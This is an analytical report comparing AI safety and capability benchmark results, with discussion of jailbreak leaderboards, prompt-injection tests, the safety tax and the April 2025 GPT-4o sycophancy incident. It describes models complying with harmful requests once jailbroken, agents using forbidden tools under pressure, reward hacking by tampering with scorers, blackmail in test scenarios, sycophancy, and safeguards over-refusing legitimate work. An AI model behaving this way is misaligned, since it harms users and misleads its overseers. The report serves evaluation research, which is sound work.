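Most safety benchmarks are exposed to this problem. Yu and colleagues classed 170 of the 210 as tests of known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 cover risks that researchers anticipate but don't fully understand, for instance by generating new variants of known attacks. Only two test for failures that nobody had foreseen.

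Stanford CRFM points out that a flaw in one AI model is often present in similar models, so publishing a new attack early can put several companies' users at risk. Its proposal for reporting AI flaws includes a coordination centre that would pass each report to the affected companies and delay public disclosure while they fix the problem. Software security has long worked in a similar way.

Developers keep test questions private for related reasons. Reed and colleagues mention safety and the risk that published questions will end up in training data. None of the three reports they examined gave an example question from its chemical and biological tests. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 referred to a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons, but an outsider could not tell whether these tested factual recall or planning. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing a single example, with dangerous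 details removed if necessary.

A joint leaderboard could combine public capability tests with a private attack set, because scores can be published without revealing the attacks. However, readers would have to trust the tester. The tester would also have to replace the attacks regularly and rerun older models on the new set, because scores from different sets would not be comparable. Secrecy prevents a joint score only when the models' names are also withheld. Kaiyom and colleagues describe a case in which the UK AI Safety Institute published results for five models without identifying them, so outsiders could not match those results with capability scores.

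### Different teams, venues and incentives

The last cause is the least well documented. Safety and capability researchers often have different skills and publish in different places, and companies have different reasons to publicise the two kinds of result. These differences may keep the scores apart, but separate teams can't explain much of the split in HELM. Four of HELM Lite's six authors also worked on HELM Safety, and HELM Capabilities uses a grading prompt from HELM Safety for its mathematics test.

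Safety testing does require some extra expertise. For HELM Safety, Stanford CRFM tried several language models as graders and found that some refused to judge the harmful replies. On one particularly difficult set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 72.8% of the replies, while GPT-4o graded all of them. This problem doesn't arise in popular frameworks for judging programming, mathematics or translation. A capability team that added a safety test and kept its usual grader might be missing many results, mostly for the worst replies.

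Outside testers also face legal uncertainty. Companies' terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which can deter people from looking for flaws. Stanford CRFM's proposal asks companies to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. Capability testers probably worry about this less, since running a benchmark is unlikely to look like an attack.

Publication venues may reinforce the division. A paper about a new jailbreak has to show that the jailbreak works, and ranking the same models on coding would add little to that argument. This is an inference from what such papers contain, and it does not explain why leaderboards are also separate.

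Companies also have different commercial incentives for the two kinds of test. A high coding score helps to sell a model, while even a good score for resisting jailbreaks reminds customers that jailbreaks exist. A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities may allow a company to release a model with weaker safeguards, so the company has less reason to test thoroughly. Stein-Perlman documents weak testing by several companies but does not show that it was deliberate. Some of it may be due to a lack of time or skill.

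None of these differences prevents a joint score, and an independent organisation could avoid most of the commercial ones. Artificial Analysis and the Center for AI Safety already run both kinds of test, so their extra work would mainly be matching the set-ups and deciding how to weight the results.

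## Does a high capability rank mean a model is hard to manipulate?

Researchers have tested several times since 2024 whether more capable models are harder to manipulate, and capability has usually been a poor guide. The correlation is positive for some kinds of misbehaviour and negative for others, and it can change a lot when testers add more models. If the most capable models were also the hardest to manipulate, a capability leaderboard would serve as a rough safety ranking, and the missing safety results would matter less.

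### An early comparison of 26 models

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether safety benchmarks measure anything that capability benchmarks miss. It starts with a matrix of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Each column is rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark dominates just because its scores are more spread out.

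They then used principal component analysis to reduce each row to a single number, the model's "capabilities score". This score is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across the models, called the first principal component. Models that do well on one of these benchmarks usually do well on the others, so the score captured 70.8% of the variation among 26 chat models. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

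The last step was to calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues reversed some of the safety scores so that higher always meant safer. A positive correlation therefore means that more capable models tended to do better on that safety test. These are some of the results:

| What the benchmark rewards | Benchmark | Rank correlation with capability |
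|---|---|---|
| Replies that a model judge rates highly | MT-Bench | +0.79 |
| Replies that people prefer in blind votes | Chatbot Arena | +0.62 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | +0.81 |
| Recognising everyday moral rules | ETHICS | +0.82 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three sets of attacks) | HarmBench | −0.28 to −0.43 |
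| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and hacking | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

The average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks was about 0.68. By that standard, about half of the safety benchmarks in the study, including MT-Bench, TruthfulQA and ETHICS, were hardly distinct from capability tests.

By contrast, the more capable models were more sycophantic and tended to be easier to jailbreak, though the evidence for the second trend is weak. With 26 models, chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.39 or stronger, positive or negative, about one time in 20, and only one of the three jailbreak correlations is stronger than that. The models are also old now, and many were small. A small model can resist a jailbreak because it can't produce a useful answer to the harmful request, which would lower the correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance even if larger models'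 safeguards were no weaker.

Ren and colleagues argue that if a safety benchmark rises whenever a developer trains a bigger model, the developer can present an ordinary capability gain as safety progress, which they call safetywashing. They want safety research to focus on properties that are empirically separable from capability, because the others will probably improve anyway.

Calibration is one example. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, penalises the squared gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, but it also adds a term, p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.24, where lower is better. The second model scores worse only because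 it is less accurate. Across the chat models tested, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of the calibration gap alone had a correlation of 0.20.

This is an argument for safety measures that don't depend on capability, not for publishing safety and capability scores separately. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark be reported with its correlation with capability, which requires both scores for the same models.

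### Pressure and persistent attacks

To minimize the role of ability, *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents tasks that they could complete with either a safe tool or a harmful one. The instructions clearly forbade the harmful tool and described the consequences of using it. Both tools would achieve the same result, but the harmful one was a shortcut because it needed no input, while the agent had to look up information before it could use the safe one. Sehwag and colleagues checked that the agent could always find this information, so its choice should reflect inclination more than skill.

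The safe tool always returned an error. The agent then received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages about, for example, a deadline or the company's finances. Its score was the share of scenarios in which it used the forbidden tool at any point. The benchmark combines each of 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure, which makes 5,874 tasks.

The average score across all models was 46.9%. OpenAI's o3 scored lowest and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 79.0%, although both were among the leading models of their time. Sehwag and colleagues concluded that general capability is "largely decoupled" from the tendency to misbehave. When asked, the models called the forbidden tools unsafe more than 99% of the time on average, so they did not lack the relevant knowledge. This fits the contrast in the earlier results between ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises moral rules, and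 sycophancy tests, which measure how it behaves.

Some of the apparent restraint depended on the harmful tools' names. When the testers gave those tools harmless-sounding names but left the warnings in place, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. The test is harsher than ordinary use, because the safe tool never works and the agent can finish the task only by breaking the rule. It is therefore better for comparing models under pressure than for estimating how often they would misbehave in ordinary use.

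Capability is also only weakly related to resistance against deliberate attacks. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, often together with their developers. Capability scores had an R² of 0.097 with jailbreak resistance, so they accounted for about a tenth of the variation. The institute's testers jailbroke every leading model they tried, but the effort required varied widely. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months. Davies attributes these gains to engineering investment rather than greater intelligence. The longer time for biological misuse supports this, since developers have put particular effort into biological safeguards.

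### One set of models, three outcomes

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared capability with three outcomes for many of the same models. The original panel had up to 22 models, released by nine developers in 2024 and 2025. The capability score was the average of standardised MMLU and GPQA results.

The first outcome was success at 40 retail customer-service tasks. The second was how often a model avoided blackmailing somebody or leaking information, over 100 decisions in fictional scenarios. The third was safety on 50 forbidden requests, each combined with three published jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues later added newer models for the second and third outcomes, which brought the panel to 41 models from 12 developers. The table gives the rank correlations with capability, with 95% intervals from resampling the models where the paper has them:

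| Outcome (higher is better or safer) | Original panel | Expanded panel |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | +0.60 (20 models) | Not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models; −0.85 to +0.09) | −0.16 (40 models; −0.54 to +0.22) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models; +0.03 to +0.60) |

Models that did better on exam questions also tended to do the job better, but they did not tend to be better at avoiding blackmail. This contrast between the first two rows of the original panel is fairly solid. On the 20 models with both results, the correlations differed by 1.00, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.48, and the gap remained large whichever developer Wang and colleagues left out.

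The separate figures for safety are much less certain. The intervals for blackmail and leaks both include zero, so the data are consistent with a strong negative relationship, no relationship or a slight positive one. Among the 19 added models alone, the correlation was +0.07. In the expanded panel, more capable models appear somewhat more resistant to jailbreaks, but the interval only just excludes zero.

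The changes between the panels may also be due to chance. The correlation rose by 0.27 for blackmail and leaks (interval −0.25 to +0.78) and by 0.26 for jailbreaks (interval −0.14 to +0.69). The expanded panel includes the original models, so it is not an independent test.

For someone choosing a model, the spread in safety scores among the stronger models matters more than the correlation. Among models with a capability score above 0.4, jailbreak safety ranged from 0.45 to 0.99, and avoidance of blackmail and leaks ranged from 0.01 to 1.00. For example, o3-mini, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 all had capability scores of about 0.8, but they scored 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19 respectively on avoiding blackmail and leaks.

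Much of this spread follows the developer. Six developers had at least four models each in the expanded panel, so Wang and colleagues could calculate the correlation with capability within each company's own range:

| Developer | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
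| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |

The more capable models were safer on both tests at Anthropic and OpenAI, but less safe on both at Meta, Google and Mistral. Any single row is weak evidence, though, because with four models, 9 of the 24 possible orders give a correlation of −0.40 or lower by chance.

A model's developer was apparently a better guide to its jailbreak resistance than its capability score. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found effect sizes of 0.34 for blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for jailbreaks, on a scale where 0 means the developer makes no difference and 1 means it accounts for all the remaining variation in rank. The jailbreak figure stayed between 0.41 and 0.69 whichever developer they removed. By comparison, capability rank accounts for about 12% of the variation in jailbreak rank (a correlation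 of 0.34, squared), which is close to Davies' figure. These are associations in one set of models, and don't show which of a company's practices made the difference.

### How the choice of safety test changes the answer

Wang and colleagues also ran established safety benchmarks on the original panel. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. InjecAgent tests resistance to prompt injection. R-Judge asks a model to read records of what other agents did and say whether each was safe. One of its measures, specificity, is the share of harmless records that the model correctly calls safe. Eighteen models completed all three, including these five:

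| Model | GPQA | AgentHarm safety | InjecAgent robustness | R-Judge specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77.2% | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.3% | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50.3% | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-Large | 44.0% | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4% | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm but nearly the most vulnerable to prompt injection. It also called almost every harmless record unsafe. Its AgentHarm result may be partly due to its low capability, because the benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Across all 18 models, the published scores on AgentHarm and InjecAgent have rank correlations with GPQA of about 0.12 and 0.29, so capability is only a weak guide to either. The two sets of safety results also agree poorly with each other, with a correlation of −0.33 across the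 19 models that completed both tests.

These benchmarks can disagree and all be right, since an agent can refuse harmful tasks from its user and still obey instructions hidden in an email. Tests of similar behaviour agreed much better. After adjusting for capability, AgentHarm had a correlation of 0.72 with the jailbreak test, because both measure compliance with harmful requests, but resampling the developers gave a wide interval, from 0.17 to 0.97.

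Correlations found in a small sample of models can disappear when more models are added. With their first seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm safety and R-Judge specificity, which looked like a trade-off between refusing harm and recognising harmless behaviour. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A claim about capability rank and resistance to manipulation therefore deserves little weight if it rests on only half a dozen models.

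The scoring formula can mislead too. R-Judge's headline score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. The program has the same flaw as one that refuses every request. The model with the best specificity, o3-mini, scored only 0.012 higher than the program.

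The choice of formula also affects how closely safety appears to track capability. F1 and specificity were calculated from the same replies to the same records, but F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU and specificity had one of only 0.16. A reader who saw only the F1 figure might conclude that smarter models are safer, while one who saw only the specificity figure might conclude that capability and safety are barely related.

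### Flagship models in 2026

Most models in these studies are now outdated. Newer tests cover fewer models but show that highly capable models differ widely in how well they resist manipulation.

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading open-weight model. The model refused every harmful request that the testers made directly, but under each of three attacks it complied with 98% to 100% of requests in every subject, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. One of the attacks had already circulated publicly for the model's previous version.

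The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so an attacker would get detailed and competent help. Its high capability gave no protection and made the failure worse. A safety evaluation that used only direct requests would have given this model a perfect score.

FAR.AI's leaderboard followed in July. It covers four flagship models, two of which, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5, were new that month, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, noted. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 that experts had guided. They call the reusable jailbreaks described earlier "universal", and counted any that met that standard in at least one subject:

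| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | Universal jailbreaks with expert guidance | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The gap is too large to be luck. Finding no successful attacks in 1,000 random attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, while the rates for Gemini and Grok were 1.8% and 6.3%. The two strongest models may still be vulnerable despite their zeros, because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies and intended the test as a minimum standard.

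Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks, so the good results did not begin with the latest release. In biology, the number of expert-guided jailbreaks fell from 10 for Grok 4.3 to 0 for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four subjects.

F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, publishes a capability score beside its security score, which makes comparison within the same month easier. According to F5 Labs (2026), the average performance of the latest flagship models in July was between roughly 38% and 53%. Their security scores, for which higher is better, ran from 93.08 to 16.25. The table adds a figure for June from F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026):

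| Model | Month in 2026 | Average performance | Security score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | July | Roughly 38–53% | 93.08 |
| GLM-5.2 | July | 51.1% | 46.58 |
| Grok 4.3 | July | Roughly 38–53% | 16.25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | June | 31.0% | 93.63 |

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 on capability but scored half as high as Claude Sonnet 5 on security. Claude Haiku 4.5 was far less capable than GLM-5.2 but scored twice as high on security, so a buyer who judged their security by capability rank would have put these two in the wrong order.

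Security scores can also change quickly, as when GPT-5.5 rose from 65.35 to 78.47 in F5 Labs' July update. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards, or the test may have changed, but a model with the same name is unlikely to have become that much more intelligent. GPT-5.5 also scored well below the Claude models on F5 Labs' test, although FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for either company's models. Counting only highly reliable jailbreaks can miss differences in how often ordinary attacks succeed.

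### The newest closed models

The best results now come from some of the most capable closed models, meaning those that developers offer only through their own services or partners. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, has reports on 78 models. Its misuse tests measure the chance that an attack seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon succeeds within one attempt. A third test measures reward hacking, which is cheating to complete a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. These are the results for three models from November:

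| Model | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, did best on all three. For the cheating test, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates across 20 models from 0.8% for Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Cheating differs from giving in to an attacker, but it can inflate a capability score if the scorer gives credit for tasks completed by breaking a rule.

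Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to make anonymous models misbehave. In the one that ended on November 27, GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of 24 models to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and the open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that open-weight models fared worst in the tracker overall. Davies had found them 15 times easier to compromise than closed models. Part of the gap comes from the filters and monitoring that closed services can add.

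These results weaken the claim that rank and resistance are unrelated. OpenAI and Anthropic now have models near the top in both capability and resistance, so a ranking of all current models would probably show a positive correlation for jailbreaks, in line with the +0.34 in Wang and colleagues' expanded panel. The negative correlations that Ren and colleagues found in 2024 no longer describe the strongest closed models well.

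But I don't think greater capability is the main reason. If it were, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro should have come much closer to their rivals in July, and Claude Haiku 4.5 should have done much worse. Investment in safeguards explains these cases better. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI credits the strongest results to more than a year of steady work on layered defences, and points out that the methods are public and already in use. Companies with the money to train a leading model can also afford to work on defences, so capability and resistance to manipulation would be correlated even if capability itself gave no protection.

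There is little evidence about sycophancy in the newest models. On Gray Swan's tests, Gemini 4 Hydrogen had a rate of 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for "dark patterns" (manipulating the user). A model's resistance to requests about chemical weapons does not predict either rate, since a filter that blocks those requests does not stop the model from agreeing with a mistaken user.

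## What can a reader not work out from two separate scores?

Capability rank is only a rough guide to safety, so someone choosing a model needs both kinds of score. But even from two accurate scores for the same model, a reader can't work out, among other things, how often the model does a job without breaking a rule.

### Success and obedience on the same task

Suppose an agent attempts 100 office tasks under a few rules, such as not sending files outside the company. It completes 80 tasks and obeys the rules on 75. The tester publishes these figures in separate tables, and a reader wants to know how many tasks the agent completed while obeying the rules.

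The answer can't be more than 75, because the agent broke a rule on the other 25. It can't be less than 55 either. The agent failed 20 tasks and broke a rule on 25, and even if those groups don't overlap, they exclude only 45 tasks. In general, if a model succeeds on a share s of tasks and obeys the rules on a share c, the share on which it does both lies between these limits:

max(0, s + c − 1) and min(s, c)

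With s = 0.80 and c = 0.75, the limits are 0.55 and 0.75. The zero covers cases in which s and c add up to less than 1, since a share can't be negative. The two extremes look like this:

| Outcome, out of 100 tasks | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, rules obeyed | 55 | 75 |
| Completed, a rule broken | 25 | 5 |
| Failed, rules obeyed | 20 | 0 |
| Failed, a rule broken | 0 | 20 |

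Both columns fit the published scores, but they describe very different agents. At the lower limit, every breach occurs on a completed task, and nearly a third of the completed tasks involve one. At the upper limit, most breaches occur on tasks the agent fails. If the employer blocked every forbidden action, the first agent could lose 25 of its 80 completed tasks and the second only 5.

Multiplying the two scores gives 60%, which is correct only if the agent obeys the rules equally often on the tasks it completes and the tasks it fails. There is no general reason to expect this. If the rules forbid a useful shortcut, as in PropensityBench, the agent will tend to break them more often on the tasks it completes, and the true figure will be lower. The true figure will be higher if the agent breaks rules because it is confused, since it will then tend to break them more often on the tasks it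 fails.

A reader often can't tell from the limits which of two models is better. Suppose a second agent completes 70% of the same tasks and obeys the rules on 90%, so it does both on between 60% and 70% of them. The first agent could be 15 points ahead (75% against 60%) or 15 points behind (55% against 70%). Averaging each agent's two scores doesn't resolve this, because the average contains no information about how successes and breaches overlap. The second agent's higher average (80% against 77.5%) therefore doesn't show that it does both more often.

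When s and c add up to at least 1, the gap between the limits is 1 minus the higher of the two scores. Separate scores are therefore nearly enough to work out the combined score for a model that almost always obeys. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs on Gray Swan's test, so the share of those runs that it completed honestly is at most 0.8 percentage points below its success rate. The uncertainty grows as testers add requirements. A model that scores 90% on each of five measures, all taken on the same tasks, might meet all five requirements on between 50% and 90% of the tasks.

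These limits assume that both scores come from the same tasks. The scores can come from separate runs of those tasks, which adds only sampling error, but most published pairs come from different tasks. Suppose the 80% comes from coding tasks and the 75% from a test with a simulated mailbox. The agent may have obeyed its rules on all the coding tasks or on none, so the share of coding tasks that it completed while obeying them could be anywhere from 0% to 80%, not just within the 55% to 75% that the formula gives.

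Many safety tests also contain no legitimate task to complete. When a model refuses to help with a weapon, there is no success to count alongside the refusal, so a reader can't calculate the share of runs that were both successful and safe. Similarly, Wang and colleagues measured success at retail jobs and avoidance of blackmail in separate scenarios. Their results are enough to compare the two rankings, but not to work out how often a model completed a retail job safely. A tester who records both outcomes for every run can count the runs that pass on both, which is how a gated score works.

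### What better refusal cost

A developer can make a model refuse more harmful requests and, in the process, make it worse at harmless work. Over-refusal is one form of this cost. A model may also reason less well on questions that it does answer, a loss that researchers call the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax by comparing a model with itself before safety training:

safety tax = reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after

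The tax is the number of points a model's capability score drops during safety training, or zero if the score doesn't drop. A leaderboard normally shows only the score after training, so a reader can't calculate the tax. Two models might both score 70% on reasoning and refuse 95% of harmful requests, even though one scored 71% on reasoning before safety training and the other 82%. A buyer may not care, since both products now perform equally well. But someone choosing which training method to copy, or whether to require one by law, would want to know that the second model lost 12 points and the first only one.

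*Safety Tax* (2025) measured this trade-off in models that reasoning training had made less safe. Further training on safety examples restored the safe behaviour but lowered accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Of two sets of safety examples, DirectRefusal restored more safety than SafeChain but lowered accuracy more. Readers would therefore rank the two sets differently depending on whether they saw only the safety scores or only the reasoning scores.

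The paper concludes that the trade-off seems unavoidable, but it considers only training for reasoning first and safety second. *SAVeR²* describes an attempt to avoid the trade-off by choosing training examples of moderate difficulty and rewarding the model for results that can be checked automatically. If such methods work, a model's refusal rate will be an even poorer guide to how much capability it lost in safety training.

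Safeguards outside the model can lower its scores too. Claude Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards. In Anthropic's tests on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to "the tasks on which our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The benchmark concentrates on work such as physics simulation, formal proofs and computational biology, so the safeguards were probably interrupting mostly harmless tasks. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

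Readers can see this loss in performance only because Anthropic published both scores. When the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came out in June, the launch table covered both versions together, with asterisks where Fable 5 scored slightly lower, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. In September Anthropic also gave that pair separate Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores, 42% for Fable 5 and 45% for Mythos 5.

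How much safeguards get in the way also depends heavily on the user's work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and put the average at under 5% of sessions. When they trigger, an older model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. But *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* charts a 100% fallback rate on ProgramBench, a programming test. Biologists had a similar problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company accepted the blocking of legitimate biology requests because misuse could be catastrophic. That may well be the right decision, but a biologist could not work out how much of the product remained usable from an average rate of interruption or a refusal score.

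Publishing refusals and useful help side by side removes some of the uncertainty. For its September system card, Anthropic gave each model 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate ones in Claude Code, its programming tool. The legitimate requests included sensitive but permitted work, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran each request 10 times, without the additional safeguards it uses in production:

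| Model | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |

Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 refused the same share of malicious requests, so they would look equal in a table of refusals. Sonnet 5 completed slightly less of the legitimate work, though the difference is only about 13 runs out of 610 and could come from two requests. Opus 5 completed the most legitimate work and refused the fewest malicious requests. Mythos 5's refusal rate was 7.1 points higher and its completion rate only 0.7 points lower, so a model can be much safer here while giving up very little helpfulness.

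### Scores from different set-ups

A model's published scores often come from different set-ups, as with Claude Opus 5.5, whose coding score includes safeguards that the refusal tests left out. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows how many set-ups a single document can contain. These are five of the tests that Anthropic ran:

| Test | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Fable 5.1 with its safeguards, maximum effort | 55.8% |
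| FrontierCode 1.1 (Main) | Fable 5.1, medium effort | 50.9% |
| Malicious requests in Claude Code | No additional production safeguards | 90.3% refused |
| Simulated influence campaigns | A variant with reduced training to refuse | 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 |
| Prompt injection (outside benchmark) | Fable 5.1, with an older model answering some requests | Anthropic's most robust model up to then |

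Anthropic identifies the set-up in each case, and each choice makes sense on its own, but combining the results can mislead. Fable's safeguards lower its Terminal-Bench score of 55.8%, while the refusal rate of 90.3% doesn't include the protection they add. Together the two figures probably make Fable look less safe than it is. Combining Mythos's 60.9% with a safety result from Fable would mislead in the other direction, because it would describe a product with the ability of the less restricted version and the protection of the more restricted one. The limits on joint success wouldn't apply to either pair even if both scores came from the same tasks.

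Readers can make a similar error when the two scores come from different effort settings, because more effort can improve one behaviour and worsen another. FrontierCode requires a model to fix a fault without changing files outside the task. As Anthropic raised Fable 5.1's effort, the model passed more correctness checks. But it also made more small, unrequested changes, such as adding a comment to a neighbouring file, and the benchmark counts any such change as a failure. Its overall score therefore peaked at medium effort. A reader who combined a correctness score from maximum effort with a score for avoiding unrequested changes from medium effort would expect better performance than the model achieves at any single setting.

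Sometimes even the tester doesn't know which system produced a score. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5, because its safeguards refused some prompts and passed others to Claude Opus 4.8. The testers couldn't readily tell which model had answered, so their results were for a mixture of the two, in proportions that varied by benchmark.

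### How much harm a failure could do

An attack success rate measures how often a model gives in, but the harm also depends on how good its help is. A simple estimate multiplies the two:

chance of usable harmful help = share of harmful requests the model complies with × share of those replies that are competent

Suppose a weak model complies with 20% of harmful requests under attack, but only 5% of those replies would actually work. The attacker gets usable help 1% of the time. A stronger model complies with 4%, but 75% of its replies would work, so the attacker gets usable help 3% of the time. The stronger model looks five times as safe by attack success rate, but it gives usable harmful help three times as often.

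Anthropic measured willingness and ability separately in its tests of influence campaigns. It put a variant of Mythos 5.1 with reduced refusal training into simulated social networks, where it could create accounts, publish posts and respond to bans. One campaign aimed to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and the other to inflame divisions between social groups. At the hardest level, the variant's median scores on the two campaigns were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, up from 24.0 and 23.5 for the equivalent variant of Mythos 5. The fully trained versions refused to take part.

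The refusal results alone show no difference between the two generations, but an attacker who got past the newer model's refusals might get considerably better help. A reader who saw only the campaign scores might conclude that any customer could run such an operation. Anthropic is cautious about the campaign scores because they are near the maximum and the targets were simulated people, who may be easier or harder to influence than real ones.

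Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that stronger models keep more of their ability when jailbroken. Any loss of ability would limit the harm a jailbroken model could do, so the same attack success rate is more worrying for a strong model than for a weak one.

A reader can't reliably estimate harm by multiplying a refusal score by a general capability score. A model that writes excellent software may know little about pathogens, and one that knows a lot about them may comply only with requests for harmless textbook facts. The tester has to judge how competently the model responds to the harmful requests it agrees to answer. Adding the two scores would also miss that greater ability makes ordinary work more valuable but successful misuse more dangerous.

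### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated GPT-4o that was clearly more sycophantic than the previous version. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the system prompt on April 27 to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o the next day.

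OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the update before release. Results were generally good on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tracked hallucination and deception, but mainly to follow progress over time.

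OpenAI had no release test that tracked sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable results, and it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

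The cause may also have been the combination of several changes in the update. Each had looked beneficial on its own, and one was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

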